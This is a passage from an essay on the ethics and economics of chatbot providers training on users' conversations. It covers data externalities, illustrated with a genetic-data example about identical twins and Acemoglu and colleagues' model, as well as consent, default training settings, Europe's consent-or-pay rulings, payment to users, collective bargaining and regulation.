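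Benn and Lazar similarly hold that self-governing communities have a presumptive right to decide how to divide what their members' data makes possible. But unlike a village, a chatbot's users live in many countries, have never made a decision together and may want different things. A country's citizens can make such a decision, but they include people who have never used the service and exclude most of the people who have. So although a group can have a complaint that none of its members has, it is harder to show that the users of an AI service are that sort of group.

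### When one person's data reveals another

Some people do lose something when others share their own data. Economists call this a *data externality*, meaning that one person's data affects other people because it reveals something about them.

Suppose a company wants to buy the genetic data of identical twins. Either twin's data reveals the genes of both. Each twin values her genetic privacy at $10, and the company gains $6 from knowing each twin's genes. Once one twin has sold, the other can't protect her privacy by refusing, so she might as well accept 10 cents. The table shows how a twin fares if the company offers each of them 10 cents.

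| | Her sister refuses | Her sister sells |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | $0 | −$10.00 |
| She sells | −$9.90 | −$9.90 |

If both refuse, neither has a reason to change her mind. If each expects the other to sell, both sell. The company can also end a joint refusal by offering one twin $10.01. She gains a cent, her sister loses $10, and the company learns about both and makes $1.99.

If both sell for 10 cents, the company makes $11.80 and the twins together lose $19.80. The trade destroys $20 of privacy for a gain of $12. Yet each twin is 10 cents better off than if she alone had refused. A deal can benefit each person who accepts it, given what the others do, and still leave them all worse off than if nobody had accepted, as with the platforms that users wish did not exist.

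The nonworseness argument can't excuse these sales, because each twin's sale harms her sister. It seems more natural to say that the company exploits the twins than to blame them for harming each other, because the company makes both offers and uses each twin's expected sale to lower the price it pays the other.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this problem with any number of users and any degree of similarity between them. A platform offers to buy data from each user that helps it predict what she is like, and she accepts if the price makes up for the privacy she would lose. The more the platform has already learned about her from other users' data, the less privacy she has left to lose, so the price falls.

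The simplest version has two similar users. The correlation between them ranges from 0, where one user's characteristics reveal nothing about the other's, to 1, where they reveal everything. The last column compares what a user's privacy is worth to her with what the same information is worth to the platform. The figures follow from Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas.

| Correlation between the users | Price of each user's data, compared with no correlation | The platform buys from both if privacy is worth up to |
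|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 times the platform's gain |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 55% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4 times |

Trade does more harm than good whenever privacy is worth more than the platform's gain, so every row except the first allows some harmful trades. The twins value their privacy at 1.67 times what the company gains. At that ratio, a harmful trade would go ahead at a correlation of 0.8 but not at 0.5. The price doesn't fall to zero in the last row because the model treats each person's data as an imprecise measurement, so a second measurement of the same thing still adds information. Once the correlation is above about 0.85, buying both users' data costs the platform less than buying only one's.

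Acemoglu and colleagues show that the harm can be so large that society would be better off without a data market. In one example, ten people who care little about privacy share data that reveals something about ten others who care more. Even a weak connection between the two groups can make the total effect negative. They also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. This gives Benn and Lazar the reason they need to treat users differently from a bakery's customers. The price of a person's data is low because other people have already revealed much of it, which remains true even if users can switch to a rival platform.

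These results also weaken the common argument that people can't care much about privacy because they give up their data for so little. A twin who sells her data for 10 cents may value her privacy at $10 but know that she can no longer protect it.

The model doesn't measure how often real data markets do more harm than good. That depends on how much people value their privacy. In the model, sharing is efficient if everyone values their privacy at less than the platform's gain. One user's conversations can also help others, for example by training an assistant to explain a rare illness more clearly.

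Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, shows that even when companies use such data to set prices, some people gain. Take an insurance policy worth either $300 or $100 to a customer. An insurer will charge $300 only if it thinks the chance that she is a high-value customer is above one in three, since otherwise it earns more by charging $100 and selling to everyone. Suppose it estimates that chance at 30%, then raises the estimate to 40% after seeing a retailer's data about a similar customer. Her price rises from $100 to $300, although neither company has received any new data about her. If the data had instead lowered the estimate from 40% to 30%, her price would have fallen. These effects vanish under perfect competition, where the insurer has no power over its prices.

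### Consent when refusing changes little

Benn and Lazar use a similar point against the idea that users consent to what companies do with their data. A user can share his data for training, share only what the service requires, or not use the service. They note that a model may need data from as few as 20% of people to make good predictions about everyone. If that many people share their data for training, the others gain very little protection by sharing only what's required. Their only real alternative is to avoid the service, which people who need the internet for work and friendship can't reasonably do. Benn and Lazar conclude that such users' consent doesn't make the practice permissible.

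This argument relies on the assumption that consent fails whenever people have no reasonable alternative, which seems too strong. Wertheimer and Miller's test also requires a threat to violate someone's rights or neglect a duty to them. Benn and Lazar deny that people have a natural right to control most data about their behaviour, so it isn't clear what right the company threatens to violate.

When the second twin sells her data for 10 cents, she consents to the company having it, but she may not accept the practice that made refusal pointless. Her agreement may be valid and still be little evidence of whether the practice is fair.

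### How chatbots use conversations

By 2025, large AI companies commonly trained on users' conversations by default. A Stanford team led by Jennifer King reviewed the privacy policies of six American developers that year, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that all six appeared to use people's chats for training unless they objected. ChatGPT's setting for this is called "Improve the model for everyone". It is on by default for personal accounts, including paid ones, while OpenAI excludes business accounts from training by default. A subscriber who never finds the setting may therefore give OpenAI her data as well as her money.

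Anthropic used to leave consumers' chats out of training unless they gave permission. In August 2025 it began asking them to choose, on a screen where the switch allowing training was already on. People who left it on also allowed the company to keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. This change fits Kuch's argument about competition, though it doesn't prove that competition caused it.

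In December 2025, Meta began using people's chats with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change did not at first apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, people could refuse only by not using the assistant.

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. Switching off training protects a user from this, because a model can't memorise a conversation that the company never trains on. But a model trained on other people's data can still guess things about her from what she types.

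The default matters more because each person's choice also affects other people's privacy. The twins could both refuse or both sell, depending on what each expected of the other. Similarly, a user gains little privacy by turning sharing off when nearly everyone else shares, but gives up much more by turning it on when almost nobody else does. A provider can therefore use the default to influence whether most people share, even though everyone is free to change the setting.

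### Consent or pay in Europe

European regulators have considered whether a company can ask people to choose between accepting the use of their data and paying a fee. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the European Union's Court of Justice held that people must be able to keep using a service while refusing uses of their data that the service doesn't need. The company should offer them an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

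Meta responded in November 2023 by offering Europeans a version of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements, from €9.99 a month. Those who didn't pay had to accept advertisements based on their data. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, said in an opinion that large platforms offering only these two options will usually fail to get valid consent. It suggested a third, free option with advertisements that use less personal data.

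A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. It found that Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less of people's data. Meta later agreed that from January 2026 Europeans could choose between fully personalised advertisements and less personalised ones that require less data.

Whether the fee was unfair depends on what people have a right to. If they have a right to keep the service while refusing the use of their data, charging them to refuse is a coercive offer. If they have no right to a free social network, the fee may just replace the advertising revenue that would otherwise pay for it. The Court's phrase "appropriate fee" is compatible with the second view. The Board's third option reflects a worry that a fee can make refusal too expensive. That worry is greater for poorer people, for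 whom €9.99 a month is a larger sacrifice.

As the case of the twins suggests, someone who pays the fee buys less privacy than she might expect, because the company can still learn about her from similar people who didn't pay. If most users accept tracking, she is mainly paying to avoid advertisements.

These decisions are about social networks, but they suggest how we might judge a chatbot. A free assistant that lets people switch off training and keep the same service already offers something like the Board's third option. Its users have more reason to object to training being on by default than to what they lose by refusing. An assistant that charged people to keep their chats out of training would be closer to Meta's original offer.

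### Paying users for their data

Many people think companies should pay users for their data. In our first example, the provider could afford to pay each user at most $2 a month. A provider that uses the data for advertising may be able to pay even less, since OpenAI's advertisements earn so little from each user. Payment makes more sense for people whose data is unusually valuable, such as translators who correct an assistant's work.

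A provider that pays each user only what his own data adds to the total will pay almost nothing, even if the data as a whole is worth $50 million a month. An alternative is the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's rule, which pays each person the average of what she would add across every possible order of joining. Suppose a company gains $12 from the data of whichever of two twins joins first, and nothing more from the other's. Each twin would then get $6. That seems a fair way to divide the money, but each twin also loses $10 of privacy. Their combined loss of $20 is more than the company could make up for by giving them everything it gained, so the best outcome is no sale.

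A tax of slightly more than $6 on each person's data could prevent the sale, because the company would lose money whether it bought from both twins at 10 cents or from one at $10.01. But the same tax would stop the company from buying the data of someone whose genes reveal nothing about anyone else, even if she valued her privacy at only $1. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a different tax for each person could produce the best result but would be impractical, while a uniform tax helps only under some conditions.

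They also propose that an intermediary process people's data before the platform gets it, removing whatever reveals something about others. This would protect a twin whose sister sells her data. The approach seems less suitable for training a chatbot, because a model is useful largely for what it learns about how people in general write and think. Removing everything people have in common would probably remove most of what the provider wants.

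### Bargaining together

If the twins bargained together, they would ask for at least $20. The company would offer at most $12, so the twins would keep their privacy. If each valued her privacy at $4, the twins and the company could agree on a total price between $8 and $12, and everyone would gain. So collective bargaining can stop harmful trades without also stopping good ones, as a ban would.

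Bargaining collectively is much harder for ten million people. If a model needs data from only 20% of users, a union would have to persuade more than 80% to withhold theirs. Each member would be tempted to leave, since her own data makes no noticeable difference and the provider could offer her a small reward. The union would also have to represent both users who would happily share everything for a better assistant and users who would refuse at any price.

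A smaller group may have more success. Professional translators, for example, already have associations and a shared interest in how the system affects their rates. A provider that wants expert corrections in a particular language may also have few other places to get them. It could still buy similar work from translators elsewhere, so the association would have the most power where its members' skills are rare.

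### Public control

Governments can set terms for everyone without persuading each user to join. They could make training opt-in, tax the use of data or require companies to share certain findings with public health researchers. Unlike payments to users, rules like these would address Benn and Lazar's complaint about knowledge and power.

But Benn and Lazar are wary of simply transferring control to the state. Governments already have great power over people, and access to people's private conversations would add to it. Benn and Lazar also think governments are bad at regulating technology, and that the companies may be the only bodies able to enforce many of the rules. They conclude that neither governments nor the companies currently have a good claim to this power.

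Rules about particular uses would avoid some of this danger, because the government could restrict what a company does with conversations without seeing them itself. It might let a provider use them to improve its assistant but not to set anyone's insurance premium. For prices, Sun proposes a more flexible rule that lets each customer decide whether a seller may use other people's data to set her price. In Sun's model this does better than either a ban or no regulation, because customers who would pay less can agree and those who would pay more can refuse. In practice, people would need to know whether their price would rise or fall, and an insurer might become suspicious of anyone who refused.

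National rules also can't fully protect the people they cover. If European users kept all their conversations out of training, a model trained on Americans' conversations could still make good guesses about Europeans.
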